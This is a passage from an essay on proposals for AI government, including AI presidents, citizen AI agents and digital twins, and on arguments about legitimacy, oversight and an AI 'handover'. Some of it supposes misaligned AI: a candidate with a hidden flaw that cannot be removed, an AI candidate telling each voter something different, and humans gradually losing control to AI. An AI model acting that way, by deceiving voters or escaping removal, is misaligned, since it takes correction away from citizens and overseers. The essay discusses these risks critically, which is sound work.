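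A voter who grants all these assumptions has little reason to reject the AI candidate, unless she thinks no machine has the right to govern. But a real voter could not know that the candidate was perfectly aligned. She would have to judge from its makers' claims, outside testers' findings and how it came across in the campaign. To show why people might want an AI president, Alexander supposes that psychopaths are fighting elections with extremely powerful AI propaganda, but the makers of a badly aligned candidate could use such propaganda too. The candidate's record would mostly be of working for people who could stop it, which might be a poor guide to how it would behave in command of an army.

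Alexander also argues that government by human politicians is worse than people admit. He blames bad politicians for deaths, poverty and crime that better ones would have prevented, and he fears that another fifty years of decline will end in dictatorship, civil war or annihilation. If he is right, an AI candidate with a small chance of a hidden flaw might still be the safer choice. That would depend largely on whether voters could remove it after four years. The AI soldiers would have to enforce the election result against an AI president, and they might share its flaw if the same company had built both.

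The third proposal, the "Parliament of Angels", would give each citizen an AI representative instead of putting a single ruler in charge. Elected representatives can be corrupt or out of touch, but citizens who vote on laws directly lack the time to study them. In California, Alexander says, interest groups put measures with attractive titles on the ballot and hide payments to themselves in the small print. Under his proposal, a citizen would train her AI by writing essays, filling in a questionnaire, or naming a favourite commentator and saying where she disagrees with them. The AI would negotiate with other citizens' AIs and vote as she would if she were smarter, better informed and willing to spend thousands of hours on the decision. She could always override it and vote herself.

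### One agent for every citizen

César Hidalgo had proposed a more cautious version, which he called "augmented democracy", in a 2018 TED talk. He starts from the fact that few people take part when governments invite them to decide things online. Madrid lets residents vote on how to spend tens of millions of euros, yet only a few proposals get more than a few dozen votes. He concludes in *Augmented Democracy* that people have enough ways to communicate but too little time and attention.

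A citizen who joins his system first gives information to a digital twin, a model built to predict how she would vote. She can answer questionnaires and share data from her daily life, such as what she reads and buys. She can withdraw any of this information later. She then picks a prediction algorithm from an open market and can switch to another at any time. For each bill before parliament, the algorithm combines her data with information about the bill and predicts her vote. Only she sees the prediction, and she corrects it when it is wrong, which gives the twin more data. The system adds up the predictions to estimate how its users as a whole would have voted.

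In Lechterman's account of the proposal, the agents also negotiate with one another over what the law should contain. Hidalgo describes a simpler process, in which a bill's authors keep rewriting it until it has enough support. They would rewrite it, for example, if 30% of people supported it, 25% rejected it and 45% abstained. He wants unofficial experiments with non-binding results, and says he does not mean to replace existing democracies. He compares the design to a dial. If every twin copied the vote of its citizen's member of Congress, the result would be the same as under the present system. A country could turn the dial to let the twins make one decision in a million, or most decisions.

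When Hidalgo wrote this, he thought the technology was not ready. Large language models have since made the idea easier to try. *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy*, by Gudino, Grandi and Hidalgo, tested it on policies from Brazil's 2022 presidential election.

Suppose parliament considers a bill to abolish the timed assessment for disability benefits and pay for the change by closing the hand therapy programme. The claimant has complained bitterly about the assessment, so her twin predicts that she would vote yes. If she checks the prediction, she may notice the clause about therapy and change the vote to no. If she is ill that week and doesn't check, and the votes are binding, her twin will vote to close a programme she needs. The right to override an agent does protect citizens, but using it takes time and attention, and they have agents because they are short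 of both.

One remedy is for the agent to ask her when it is unsure. In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders propose AI "proxies" that would learn a citizen's views, advise her and perhaps eventually vote for her. Each citizen would choose how often her proxy consulted her. This would help with the bill about assessments only if the agent realized that the therapy clause mattered to her. It might not ask, because an agent can be confident even when it is wrong.

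Schneier and Sanders think that representation works badly today because so little information passes between citizens and politicians. A few issues decide an election, and the winner claims a mandate for everything else. Referendums give voters more say over policy but usually offer only a yes or a no, so a popular idea can fail because of a poorly worded clause and not get another vote for years. AI proxies could continuously choose among many options for each person. They could also help people who are a minority in every district and so never elect anyone, since each of them would have their own proxy. Schneier and Sanders would also allow proxies to speak for children, animals and future generations, although somebody would have to decide what positions those proxies should take. They think most of this is far in the future, and they worry that people who leave politics to their proxies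 will lose the ability to practise it.

Lavi (2025) goes further in *One Person, One Bot* and would let the agents pass laws. She accepts that the public can be manipulated, and that people may answer carelessly when they do not have to put their opinions into effect. To guard against this, she proposes a constitution that the agents could not easily change. Lechterman doubts that direct democracy of any kind would serve people well, because governing is difficult and politicians can specialize in it while everyone else does other work. He also thinks that it might favour citizens with more education, leisure or motivation. An agent that did all the work would reduce some of that inequality, but it would still represent a person who had given it twenty pages of essays better than one who had ticked six boxes.

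Hidalgo's twin is a delegate that tries to predict what the citizen would actually choose, and she can tell it when it is wrong. Alexander's agent is closer to a trustee, because it votes as she would if she were wiser. Nobody can check that prediction, because the wiser citizen does not exist. If she objects to a vote, the agent can always reply that she would have agreed had she known more, which might be true but is also what a bad trustee would tell her.

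### If good results justify democracy

Alexander and Hidalgo argue mainly from the failings of present politics. Lechterman instead starts from philosophers' reasons for valuing democracy. Instrumentalists value it for its results, since democracies tend to respect human rights, settle conflicts peacefully, grow prosperous, moderate inequality and give people much of what they want. Lechterman imagines an AI ruler, the algocrat. If it could achieve all these things more reliably, and if engineers had overcome its biases and made it safe from hackers, a consistent instrumentalist would be morally obliged to hand over power.

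Other philosophers value democracy because it treats citizens as equals, and Lechterman thinks the algocrat challenges their view too. Kings and oligarchs insult their subjects by claiming to be worth more than them. The algocrat would not live among citizens or enjoy privileges, so everyone would be equally subject to it. This argument holds only if no group of people controls the algocrat. If a company could change its instructions, the company's directors would have far more power than other citizens, and the same objection would apply to them as to oligarchs.

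Lechterman argues that either democracy may one day become obsolete or its defenders need better reasons for it, and he considers self-government a possible reason. He does not conclude that people should build an algocrat.

An instrumentalist also has a reply that does not depend on self-government. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper argued that the important question in politics is how people can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. Someone who values democracy for this reason cares more about the worst results than the average ones. She might reject an algocrat that did better in ninety-nine years out of a hundred but could not be stopped in the hundredth. Lechterman assumes this worry away with the condition that the algocrat's defects "can be overcome", but a real country would have to decide whether to adopt one before it knew whether that condition held.

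Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, reaches the same point by starting from a proposal to govern by lottery. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero has suggested replacing elected parliaments with a separate legislature for each area of policy, such as agriculture or defence spending. Each would have about three hundred members, drawn at random from the public to serve for three years, with a hundred replaced every year. Guerrero's main concern is capture, where rich and powerful interests gain control of politicians. He expects his legislatures to be more responsive to the public and to govern better.

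Slater argues that if responsiveness and good government are all that matter, a sufficiently advanced AI system would beat the lottery. He calls it Landru, after a computer that rules a planet in *Star Trek*. Landru could register everyone's views, weigh them equally, and change a policy as soon as opinion changed. It also would not need years to learn about agriculture. Slater imagines that it might come to power because politicians keep adopting its proposals, which are good, until the politicians seem to be expensive middlemen. One of them then rejects its advice, things go wrong, and the outraged public votes in a referendum to follow Landru automatically.

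Slater, who does not want Landru to rule, uses the example to show that something besides responsiveness and good government must matter. He thinks it matters whether the public authorizes the decisions. He also notes that Guerrero never claimed those two values were the only ones.

Henrik Skaug Sætra was more willing to accept rule by AI. In *A Shallow Defence of a Technocracy of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he considered objections about participation, legitimacy, machines' lack of morality, transparency and accountability. He concluded that none of them is a decisive objection to rule by AI, provided that people have mechanisms of control and backup and still decide society's direction and fundamental goals. Those conditions make his position easier to accept, but they leave much of politics to humans. They are also hard to meet fully, since an AI that decided who counted as "unable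 to work" would already be setting some of the goals.

### Donors, attention and consistency

All these proposals rely on a few supposed advantages of machines. The most popular is that an AI system has no career to advance and no donors to please. Lechterman mentions that such a system would be hard to bribe. Politicians give donors special treatment. In an experiment that Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published in 2016, a political organization asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with local campaign donors, but told only some of the offices, chosen at random, that these people had donated. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when their office had been told.

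An AI administrator would have no campaign to pay for, so it would not need to treat donors better. But even if the system has no ambitions, its developer and owner may. A company that supplies a benefits system wants the ministry to renew its contract, and if the ministry wants to spend less, the company has a reason to build a strict system. Guerrero's argument about capture also counts against Landru. He thinks that bribing a member of one of his legislatures would be a poor investment, because each member has a small influence over one area for three years. By the same reasoning, lobbyists would gain far more by influencing the people who train a single AI system that decided everything indefinitely.

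A political career can corrupt politicians, but the wish to be re-elected also makes members of parliament answer letters from people they will never meet.

A member of the US House of Representatives has about 760,000 constituents and cannot answer all of them well. An AI system's clearest advantage is that it could read every submission about the assessment rules, in any language, and connect a complaint from one town with the same complaint from another. No minister can do this, and civil servants do it slowly. The system could still miss people who never write to the government or go online. Lechterman (2023), in *The Philosophical Challenges of Augmenting Democracy with AI*, warns that personal agents could widen the digital divide. Someone would also still have to decide how much weight to give each submission when they conflict.

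Attention on this scale requires a great deal of personal information, and a government that could predict every citizen's vote would know who opposed it. Lavi is not very worried, arguing that banks and armies protect their data, that people care less about political privacy than they used to, and that anonymity matters less once power is spread among all citizens. Her last argument applies only once the scheme has succeeded. Until then, the claimant depends on the ministry for her income, so she has good reason to hide how she would vote.

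There is strong evidence that humans are inconsistent, including in decisions about disability benefits. Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and Alexander Strand (2013) compared examiners in the American Social Security disability programme, some of whom approved far more applications than others. They estimated that about 23% of applicants might have received a different first decision from a different examiner. An AI administrator that applied one standard to everyone would stop decisions from depending on which examiner an applicant was given.

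Consistency might be the wrong standard, though. When one of fifty examiners is unusually harsh, a comparison with the other forty-nine examiners' approval rates reveals it, and a claimant who draws the harsh one may do better on appeal. If one system decides every case too harshly, there is nothing to compare it with, and an appeal to another copy of it will probably fail. A ministry could guard against this by sending a sample of cases to human examiners and to systems from other companies. Decisions in the sample would be a little less consistent, but the ministry could discover a mistake it was making everywhere. A single system may also be inconsistent over time. If its developer replaces the model over a weekend, two identical claims could have different results on Friday and Monday.

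### Who designs the agents

Even if each citizen has her own agent, to avoid giving a single developer too much power, whoever designs the agents still makes choices that affect the laws. Designers decide which sources of information an agent relies on, how it words its questions, how sure it must be before it votes without asking, and what it does for people who never answer. They can affect a bill through these choices without conspiring or even having an opinion about it.

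Small errors by the agents can reverse the result of a vote. Suppose that 52% of citizens support a bill and 48% oppose it. If the agents misread 5% of the supporters as opponents and make no other mistakes, the bill will fail with 49.4% of the vote, even though the agents were right about more than 97% of citizens. If they misread 5% of people on each side, the bill will pass with 51.8%. A slight bias in one direction can therefore do more harm than a larger number of mistakes that cancel out. A citizen who checks her own agent is unlikely to discover the bias, because her agent probably voted correctly.

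Hidalgo anticipates the worry about designers. He would model the system on email, where anyone can run a server and nobody controls them all, rather than on Facebook, where one company runs the network. Citizens would choose where to keep their data, and the algorithms would compete. He admits that such a system is harder to update. Open competition also does not always last, and a few large companies now handle much of the world's email. If most of the competing algorithms were built on the same two or three language models, they could all share the same biases, and switching between them would not help.

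Someone also has to set the system up. Lavi calls this the most pressing worry about her own proposal and considers it almost a paradox. Only a powerful central organization could introduce the system, which, if it worked, would take power away from the people who run that organization. Citizens would need leaders who built the system and then stepped aside, and people who seek power seldom do that. Lavi's only answer is that the idea has a small chance if somebody develops it and none otherwise.

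Developers already decide what values their models have. Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project once asked about a thousand Americans to help revise the written principles for Claude. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that the companies alone decide whether and how to use such advice, which makes it little more than market research. This may be acceptable for a commercial product, since people can switch to another one. If the same model became Alexander's president or commanded his army, the people who made the final decisions about its principles would have more power than any voter.

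Defenders can reply that every political system has designers. Fifty-five men met in Philadelphia in 1787 to draft the American constitution, and party officials still choose most of the candidates voters see. But the draft was a few pages long, anyone who could read could argue about it before it took effect, and later generations have amended it without needing its drafters' permission. A model's written principles can be published too, but its behaviour comes from training, and citizens cannot tell whether it follows those principles by inspecting its billions of numbers. They would have to rely on tests, and it matters whether those tests are run by the company or by someone it cannot dismiss. It also matters who can change the model afterwards, because if only the company can, the company governs, even if the AI is not self-interested.

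## The case that good decisions do not make a government legitimate

Suppose an AI administrator takes over disability benefits, and after ten years everyone agrees that it identifies the right claimants more often than officials ever did. Some people would still object, because they think a claimant could admit that the system had decided her case correctly and still ask what gave it the right to decide. Better engineering would not answer her question, since she already accepts that the decision was correct.

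Legitimacy here means a government's right to rule. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) distinguishes this prescriptive sense from a descriptive one, in which a government is legitimate if people believe it has the right to rule. A popular dictator may be legitimate in the descriptive sense and still have no right to rule, so a survey that found wide support for AI government would not settle whether it had that right.

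Philosophers disagree about where a government's right to rule comes from. John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), describes pure instrumentalists, who think it comes entirely from good results, and pure proceduralists, who think it comes entirely from how a government makes its decisions. He finds both views odd. An instrumentalist might have to approve of treating witnesses cruelly if this led to more accurate verdicts, and a proceduralist might have to approve of a respectful process that clearly led to a terrible decision. Danaher thinks that results and procedures both count. People who reject AI government as illegitimate can agree with him, since they only need to believe that good results are not enough.

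### Knowing better and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing better than others does not give anyone a right to rule them. He is answering the case for "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best. Its premises are that some political outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure produces them, and that some people are better than others at recognizing which these are. It concludes that decisions would be more legitimate if those people made them. Estlund is willing to grant that some people know better, but to anyone who claims power on such grounds he replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Similarly, a surgeon may know far better than her patient that he needs an operation, but she still needs his consent to operate.

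A patient who refuses an operation usually harms only himself, but a country must have some rule about disability benefits, and somebody has to make it. Estlund argues that knowing the most does not by itself entitle anyone to do so. He thinks a government that forces people to obey needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, and people can reasonably dispute any list of the wise. John Stuart Mill, for example, wanted to give educated people extra votes. Someone could agree that education improves judgment and still suspect that the educated share some other trait, perhaps one that nobody has identified, that makes their judgment worse. Giving everyone one vote avoids the need for a list. Results still matter to Estlund, who thinks that democracy has authority partly because it tends to do better than deciding at random.

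People could reasonably suspect an AI administrator of bias, as they could an educated class, because it may have picked one up in training that no test has found. Their suspicion would be weaker where they could check its judgment independently. Nobody reasonable doubts that computers play chess better than people, and a tax authority can investigate whether the returns its system flagged were fraudulent. If a machine's political judgment ever became as hard to doubt as its skill at chess, Estlund's requirement would no longer rule it out. This is hard to imagine for a question such as how much healthy taxpayers owe to sick ones, because people disagree about what would count as a right answer. His argument is therefore stronger against a machine that sets the aims of policy than against one that looks for fraud.

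### Equal standing

Niko Kolodny, in *The Pecking Order* (2023), traces the value of democracy to people's objection to being anyone's inferior. A servant whose master is always kind can still object to having a master. Officials have more power than other citizens, so democracies need a way to keep them from becoming masters. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, draw on Kolodny to explain how voting does this. All use of state power remains subject to a procedure in which every citizen has an equal right to take part, so a claimant is still the equal of the minister who decides how much money she gets.

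It is less clear that a machine could be anyone's master. Kolodny is concerned with inferiority to other natural persons. A storm has great power over a village, but the villagers are not its inferiors. An AI ruler that no person controlled might likewise have power over people without making them its inferiors. This would support Lechterman's argument that an algocrat need not insult its subjects as kings do.

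One reply is that an AI government, unlike a storm, would tell people what to do, claim that they had a duty to obey, and punish them if they refused. Living under it would therefore be more like having a master than like having bad weather. Another reply is that equality means more than having no superior. Lazar and Manuali describe citizens as equals because each has a share in controlling the state, and people with no control over it would not be equals in this sense. Anyone who finds neither reply convincing will have to object to the algocrat on other grounds, or object only to the people who built it.

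### Systems that nobody can follow

Danaher models his argument on Estlund's. He uses "algocracy" to mean a system in which algorithms collect and organize the information for decisions, and so limit how people can take part in those decisions. The term does not imply that machines seize power. Danaher is more concerned about opacity, meaning that people cannot understand how such a system reaches its results, than about the secret gathering of personal data that worries many critics.

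Danaher illustrates this with Amazon's warehouses. People used to stock warehouses in ways that anyone could follow, with books in one place and kitchen goods in another. Amazon's algorithm instead puts each item wherever there is room on the shelves, which saves space and speeds up orders. The workers understand the purpose of the system, but they cannot find anything without its directions. He fears that governments could end up in the same position, adopting each new system for a good reason until nobody understands how the state makes its decisions.

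He argues that legitimate decision procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them, and that increasing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by limiting both. If a tax authority uses a system to decide whom to investigate, he thinks people must be able to examine and criticize the factors it uses, because the authority has coercive power over them and they are its moral equals. He does not demand that citizens read code, but he thinks it is not enough for them to know that the system looks for likely tax evaders.

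Engineers could try to build more understandable systems, but Danaher sees three obstacles. Companies and governments keep many algorithms secret, machine learning produces rules that even programmers often cannot explain, and each new program runs on top of many older ones written by different people. He would still rather find some way for people to stay involved than have governments give up algorithms and lose their benefits. Algorithms can help an understaffed agency catch tax evaders, and a carefully built system might be less biased than the officials it replaces.

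None of the solutions Danaher considers fully satisfies him. European law has given people some right to human review of important automated decisions since 1995, but a reviewer can do little if she cannot interpret the system. If the law allowed only systems that specialists could interpret, ordinary citizens and judges would depend on the specialists, and epistocracy would return. Danaher also considers drugs or implants that would improve everybody's reasoning. He thinks modest improvements would not help people follow a system that draws on billions of pieces of data, although they might help if the law also allowed only systems that the ablest people could understand.

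*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* objects that Danaher oversimplifies. It argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of people's rights and of duties that rulers owe them, and that algorithms do not seem to have such duties. But a ministry that installs an algorithm still has duties to the public. If the claimant has a right to know why she lost her benefit, she can demand the explanation from the ministry. The objection would be more serious for an AI ruler with no ministry behind it, because nobody would owe her an explanation.

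### Reasons that a claimant can contest

While Danaher writes about public decisions in general, Ludvig Beckman, Jonas Hultin Rosenberg and Karim Jebari (2022) focus on courts and agencies, which apply laws that a legislature has already made. They start from the political philosopher Thomas Christiano's view that a just society must treat people as equals in a way that people can see. People need to be able to check this because they disagree about justice, make mistakes and favour their own interests. Without those problems, it might be enough to treat people equally in secret.

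Beckman and colleagues derive a principle of publicity from this. An agency must have reasons that connect its decision to the law and the facts of the case, and the person affected must have access to those reasons. Unlike a general demand for open government, the principle protects people when the state applies the law to them, not when they help make it. It allows some secrecy, such as closing a court when the defendant is a child.

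Machine learning can fail on both counts. Suppose the benefits system rejects the claimant because 83% of people with similar medical files were able to work. That figure describes other people, so she cannot disprove it by describing her own hands. An official might instead have written that the law covers only people who cannot do any paid work, and that according to her file she can type for an hour. She could contest this, perhaps by showing that the file is two years old and she can now type for only five minutes.

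Beckman and colleagues do not reject every use of machine learning. They ask how officials use a system in practice, whether it replaces decisions for which people used to get accessible reasons, and whether the surrounding institutions ensure that somebody still gives such reasons. Human officials can hide their real motives too, so a system should be compared with what officials actually did.

Language models have changed this problem, since they can write the letter explaining a decision as well as an official can. The letter may not describe what produced the decision. But an official who dislikes the claimant can also write a letter that gives lawful reasons, and appeals deal with this by testing those reasons. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the US Supreme Court held that judges must assess an agency's order on the grounds the agency gave. A legislature could apply the same rule to an AI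 administrator, so that a decision failed whenever its stated reason failed. The claimant could then contest that reason even if nobody could see inside the model. The rule would not reveal a bias that always came with a plausible excuse, so somebody would also have to compare decisions across many claimants.

### An AI that voters elect and can dismiss

These arguments are easiest to make against a machine that nobody chose. A harder case is an AI system that wins a free election, as in one of Alexander's proposals. Suppose voters elect one as minister for social security for four years. It gives reasons for every decision, parliament can dismiss it by a simple vote, and enough officials still have the skills to run the benefits office without it. In IFFS's *Are public decisions made by artificial intelligence democratically okay?*, the political scientist Eva Erman says the legitimacy of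 AI decisions will depend on transparency and accountability, and this minister seems to offer both. But Lazar and Manuali think AI representatives seem a bad idea on first principles, although they grant that there may be more to say and cite Burgess (2022) as more favourable.

Estlund's objection fails here because the voters made the machine boss, in an election that gave everyone's judgment equal weight. Those who voted against it have the same reason to accept the result as when they lose to a human candidate. A critic could still insist that only a person may hold office, but would need a different argument, such as Madison's view that lawmakers must live under their own laws.

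Kolodny's argument still applies mainly to the people who built the AI minister. Citizens gave the minister its power and can take it away, so it is hardly their master. But the company that trained it could be, if it can retrain the minister at will. Parliament could require its own approval for any change to the model during the minister's term. That would protect equality, though engineers would have to wait for a vote before repairing a dangerous fault.

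Danaher's argument is the hardest to answer. A human minister's reasons are usually about as complicated as voters' own, even though voters cannot see into her mind. An AI minister might set a benefit rate because of thousands of small effects on rents, wages and hospital admissions, which no voter could follow even if it listed them all. It could offer a simpler explanation, but people would then be debating the simplification rather than the actual reasons. In practice they would judge the minister by its results, as they judge a weather forecast. A law could forbid it to act on reasons it could not explain to an ordinary voter, but it would then make somewhat worse decisions, and people who voted for it because of its intelligence would get less of what they wanted. The objection from publicity is easier to meet, because the rule that a decision fails if its stated reason fails would work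 for an elected machine too.

The election might also be a weaker safeguard than it looks. A human candidate makes the same speech to thousands of people, and journalists can compare her promises. An AI candidate could talk privately with every voter and emphasize different things to each. It might win without defending all its promises before the same audience. Electoral law could require it to campaign in public, or to publish its conversations, with voters' names removed.

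Lazar and Manuali also value political participation for its own sake, as part of a good life. Someone who votes for an AI minister participates as much as someone who votes for a human one. But citizens would lose out if machines won most offices, because they would have few left to hold and little experience of governing if they ever had to take over again.

An election would not justify giving an AI permanent power. In November 1852, French voters chose overwhelmingly to restore a hereditary empire under Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte, who had seized power in a coup the year before. Even if that vote had been free, it is hard to see how it could have bound people who were too young to vote or not yet born. If voters elected an AI ruler that nobody could remove, the next generation could ask it Estlund's question, and its only answer would be that their parents had elected it.

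### The dispute of November 2026

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relied on the argument from legitimacy when Axios linked his company with support for a handover. On 25 November 2026, Mills published her report about Anthropic employees who favour one. She describes their view as a consensus among some of the staff, citing unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions. She also cites unnamed sources for the claim that top executives at other companies are increasingly pushing back against it.

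Other evidence in the article is on the record but harder to interpret. An old company slide, made public during a lawsuit, contains the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box". Garrison Lovely, who writes Obsolete, attributes it to Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders. In Lovely's fuller quotation, the phrase appears in brackets in a question about the company's vision of a better world, so it is hard to tell how seriously Kaplan meant it. Amodei had said in an interview that people would want to turn safety-critical decisions over to AI. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decided worse.

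Anthropic's spokesperson answered by describing how the company trains Claude and saying that Amodei had often argued publicly for human control. Neither point addresses what employees believe.

Amodei replied the same day in the post that NDTV Profit reprinted. He wrote that defenders of autocracy had claimed since Greek and Roman times that it makes better, faster or more decisive decisions than democracy. He doubted this, but thought that even if it were true, people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He thought this argument against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI".

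The comparison works well for an AI ruler that nobody can remove, but less well for the elected minister, because the public can dismiss that minister and people under an autocrat cannot dismiss their ruler. His distinction between governing and automating particular tasks also does not settle whether a machine may decide a disability claim, because software can perform that task but the decision also exercises state power over the claimant.

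Rival executives had publicly taken the same position as Amodei on whether AI should govern. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said earlier that month that he wanted people to have "the agency over the future". Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports Amodei's complaint that some rivals repeat slogans about human control without making their products any different.

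Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a fuller account of what he opposes in *The Silent Consensus*, an essay published by OpenAI that presents his own views, not the company's. He imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts, invest and manufacture better than people can, even people using AI. If human managers only slow the company down, they have a strong incentive to step aside. If this happens throughout the economy, people lose control of it without anyone having decided that they should. Ball allows that people might benefit greatly if the machines valued them. The essay's title refers to the expectation that human primacy will end, which people in the industry seldom state openly. Ball told Mills that this view was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, some of whom think it good and some of whom do not. That is his impression, and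 he gives no count.

Ball based the essay on a lecture at Harvard in October. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a critical account of the lecture, reports that he defended continued human control on the grounds that people built civilization, so the conversation about its future should remain a human one even if AI systems join it. The reviewer complains that Ball said too little about what people should value or do with their control. His argument also differs from Estlund's and Kolodny's in a way that matters for the claimant, because it supports government by humans over government by machines but would also allow a human dictator.

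Lovely argued that if AI needs legitimate democratic government, as Amodei says, the public should first have decided whether anyone may build a technology to replace human labour, and no public has voted on that. He also quotes a February podcast in which Amodei suggested that representative governments might one day contribute to Claude's written principles, but said he would not do this now because legislation is so slow. Contributing to those principles is a narrower matter than governing a country, but Amodei's reason for waiting fits awkwardly with his later statement that legitimacy must not give way to efficiency.

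Amodei could answer that people rarely vote on inventions before they exist. Lovely thinks powerful AI is more like nuclear weapons, and that nobody would let an entrepreneur who developed those first decide how much say governments should have. Amodei told CBS that he would favour some kind of oversight or joint governance by a group of democratic governments, because a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a company could. He expected this to take years, but Lovely points out that Amodei also thinks extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year.

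Lovely sees some merit in giving machines control where they are better at providing what everyone prefers, but he objects to a few technologists making that choice permanently for everybody. Even people who would welcome an AI government could agree with him, since they might still think the public must make that choice.

### AI that holds no office

People who think good results are not enough can still welcome AI that informs those who decide. Lazar and Manuali argue that people with opposed interests need a way to settle disputes that is fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge. A majority vote meets these requirements if a constitution protects basic rights and permanent minorities. A large language model may give a different answer the next time, and the losing side cannot check how it reached its answer or whether somebody tampered with it, so it does not meet them.

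Lazar and Manuali would therefore keep language models out of formal decisions and use them in the "informal public sphere", where citizens look for information, argue with one another and hold the government to account. For example, a model could explain the benefit rules to someone who struggles with the national language, or reorder a social media feed so that it encourages less extremism. In 2024 they thought that models were not yet reliable enough for this, but that researchers could probably fix the problem.

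In *Fostering More Inclusive Democracy with AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2023) would bring AI closer to government by using it to support the many attempts to involve ordinary citizens in making policy. About 1.5 million people took part in France's Great National Debate in 2019, but politicians often cannot cope with so much material and end up ignoring it. AI could translate between participants, moderate their discussions and summarize the results, while the citizens would still do the deliberating. In December 2022, Meta used AI to manage speaking times and pace when 6,000 users from 32 countries, speaking 19 languages, discussed bullying in virtual reality. Landemore acknowledges that nobody has shown that AI moderators are better than human ones, but they would be much cheaper, so many more people could take part.

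Landemore cites research in which trained undergraduates judged AI summaries of deliberations to be 50% more accurate than those by human coders. Lazar and Manuali are more doubtful, citing a 2023 attempt to use language models to summarize public comments to an American government agency. The models often introduced small but significant changes of meaning. Models also tend to report what many people said and miss the unusual comment, which might be the only one to mention that a timed assessment humiliates people. Newer models may well do better on both counts. But Lazar and Manuali would hold even a good model to a higher standard than a civil servant, because civil servants' biases partly cancel out, while one model could repeat the same bias in every consultation. They also suspect that public debate suffers more from a shortage of willing participants than from a shortage of moderators,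 and that people compromise more readily when they meet in person.

Danaher considered giving every citizen an AI assistant to help her understand the other systems that affect her life. He worried that she would depend on whoever had built it, and that she might simply follow its advice. In chess, he noted, teams of a person and a computer were then playing the best games, but top players could weaken these teams because they overruled the computer too readily. A citizen who learned from this to defer to her assistant would still have a vote, but the assistant would in effect decide how she used it.

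An AI system can therefore have great influence without holding any office. If most voters and members of parliament consulted the same two or three models, the companies that trained those models might affect the law more than any minister does. Kolodny's concern about unequal influence would apply to those companies even if humans still made every decision. People who want AI only as an aid have reason to want many independent AI assistants, and legislators who sometimes read bills themselves.

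### Where the three positions part

No experiment can show whether good results are enough to justify power. But there is evidence on other questions that divide people who doubt a machine can represent anyone, people who would prefer one to politicians, and people who think rule by one would be illegitimate.

One question is whether machines or politicians know better what people want. Defenders of AI government expect machines to know far more, while those who stress human experience expect machines to miss whatever nobody has put into words. People concerned with legitimacy could concede that machines know more. It would be more awkward for them if elected politicians turned out to know very little about their own voters, because elections would then connect governments with the public less than they suppose.

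Defenders and critics of AI government also disagree about what it takes to represent someone's feelings. The defenders' case requires a machine to recognize that the claimant feels humiliated and to change how it treats her. However well the machine does this, it will not satisfy someone who thinks a representative must be able to share her distress. It also matters whether the claimant accepts such a response from a machine.

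Defenders and critics of AI government also disagree about whether many people's values can be combined into one aim for a machine to pursue. Defenders often write as if a sufficiently capable system could find out what the public as a whole wants. But the public may not want any one thing until someone decides how to weigh people's conflicting wishes. In that case the machine or its designers must make that decision, which raises the question of what gave them the right.

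Defenders and critics of AI government also disagree about how well it would correct its mistakes. Defenders expect it to notice problems sooner than a ministry does and fix them everywhere at once. Critics expect mistakes to last longer when few people understand the system and nobody can easily overrule it. Governments have already let much simpler software decide who gets benefits and who must repay them, and some of those decisions were wrong on a large scale.

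## How well AI systems and politicians know what people want

Elected politicians have strong reasons to know what voters want, and they spend much of their working lives meeting them. Yet when researchers ask politicians what share of the public supports a policy, their estimates are often far off. An AI system could therefore know people better than politicians do without being very accurate.

### How politicians misread the public

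The best-known American evidence comes from *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron 2017; final version 2018). Broockman and Skovron collected 3,765 survey responses from state politicians in 2012 and 2014. In 2014, about 1,800 legislators and candidates estimated what percentage of people in their district would agree with statements about guns, immigration, abortion, same-sex marriage and birth control. Broockman and Skovron compared these estimates with how people in those districts had answered a national survey of 56,200 Americans.

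On all seven issues, politicians on average thought their districts were more conservative than they were. The average error was smallest, at about 4 percentage points, on whether employers with religious objections could refuse to cover birth control. It was largest on background checks for gun buyers, which about 84% of people in the average district supported. Politicians put the figure at 48%. Politicians in both parties overestimated how conservative their districts were, Republicans more than Democrats. They did know which districts were more liberal than others.

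Broockman and Skovron suspected that politicians overestimated how conservative their voters were because they mistook the views of the people who contacted them for those of the public. In 2008, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their member of the House of Representatives. But politicians in several other countries also overestimate how conservative their voters are, and Dias, Lucas and Sheffer (2026) report in *Beyond the mean* that later research has not supported this explanation.

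*Inaccurate Politicians*, by Walgrave, Jansen and colleagues, is the broadest study outside the United States. It draws on interviews with 866 national and regional politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland in 2018 and 2019. Of these, 488 estimated what the general public thought of about eight current policy proposals. Their average error was 17.6 percentage points, and on 29% of the proposals they put the majority on the wrong side. Most of the majorities they misjudged were 60% or more, so close calls do not explain the errors.

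Random guesses would have been wrong by about 30 points, so the politicians clearly knew something about public opinion. But Walgrave and colleagues gave the same task to ordinary citizens, who were wrong by 20.9 points. A career in politics seems to improve accuracy by only about three points. Politicians did no better with their own parties' voters, misjudging their support for a policy by about 20 points.

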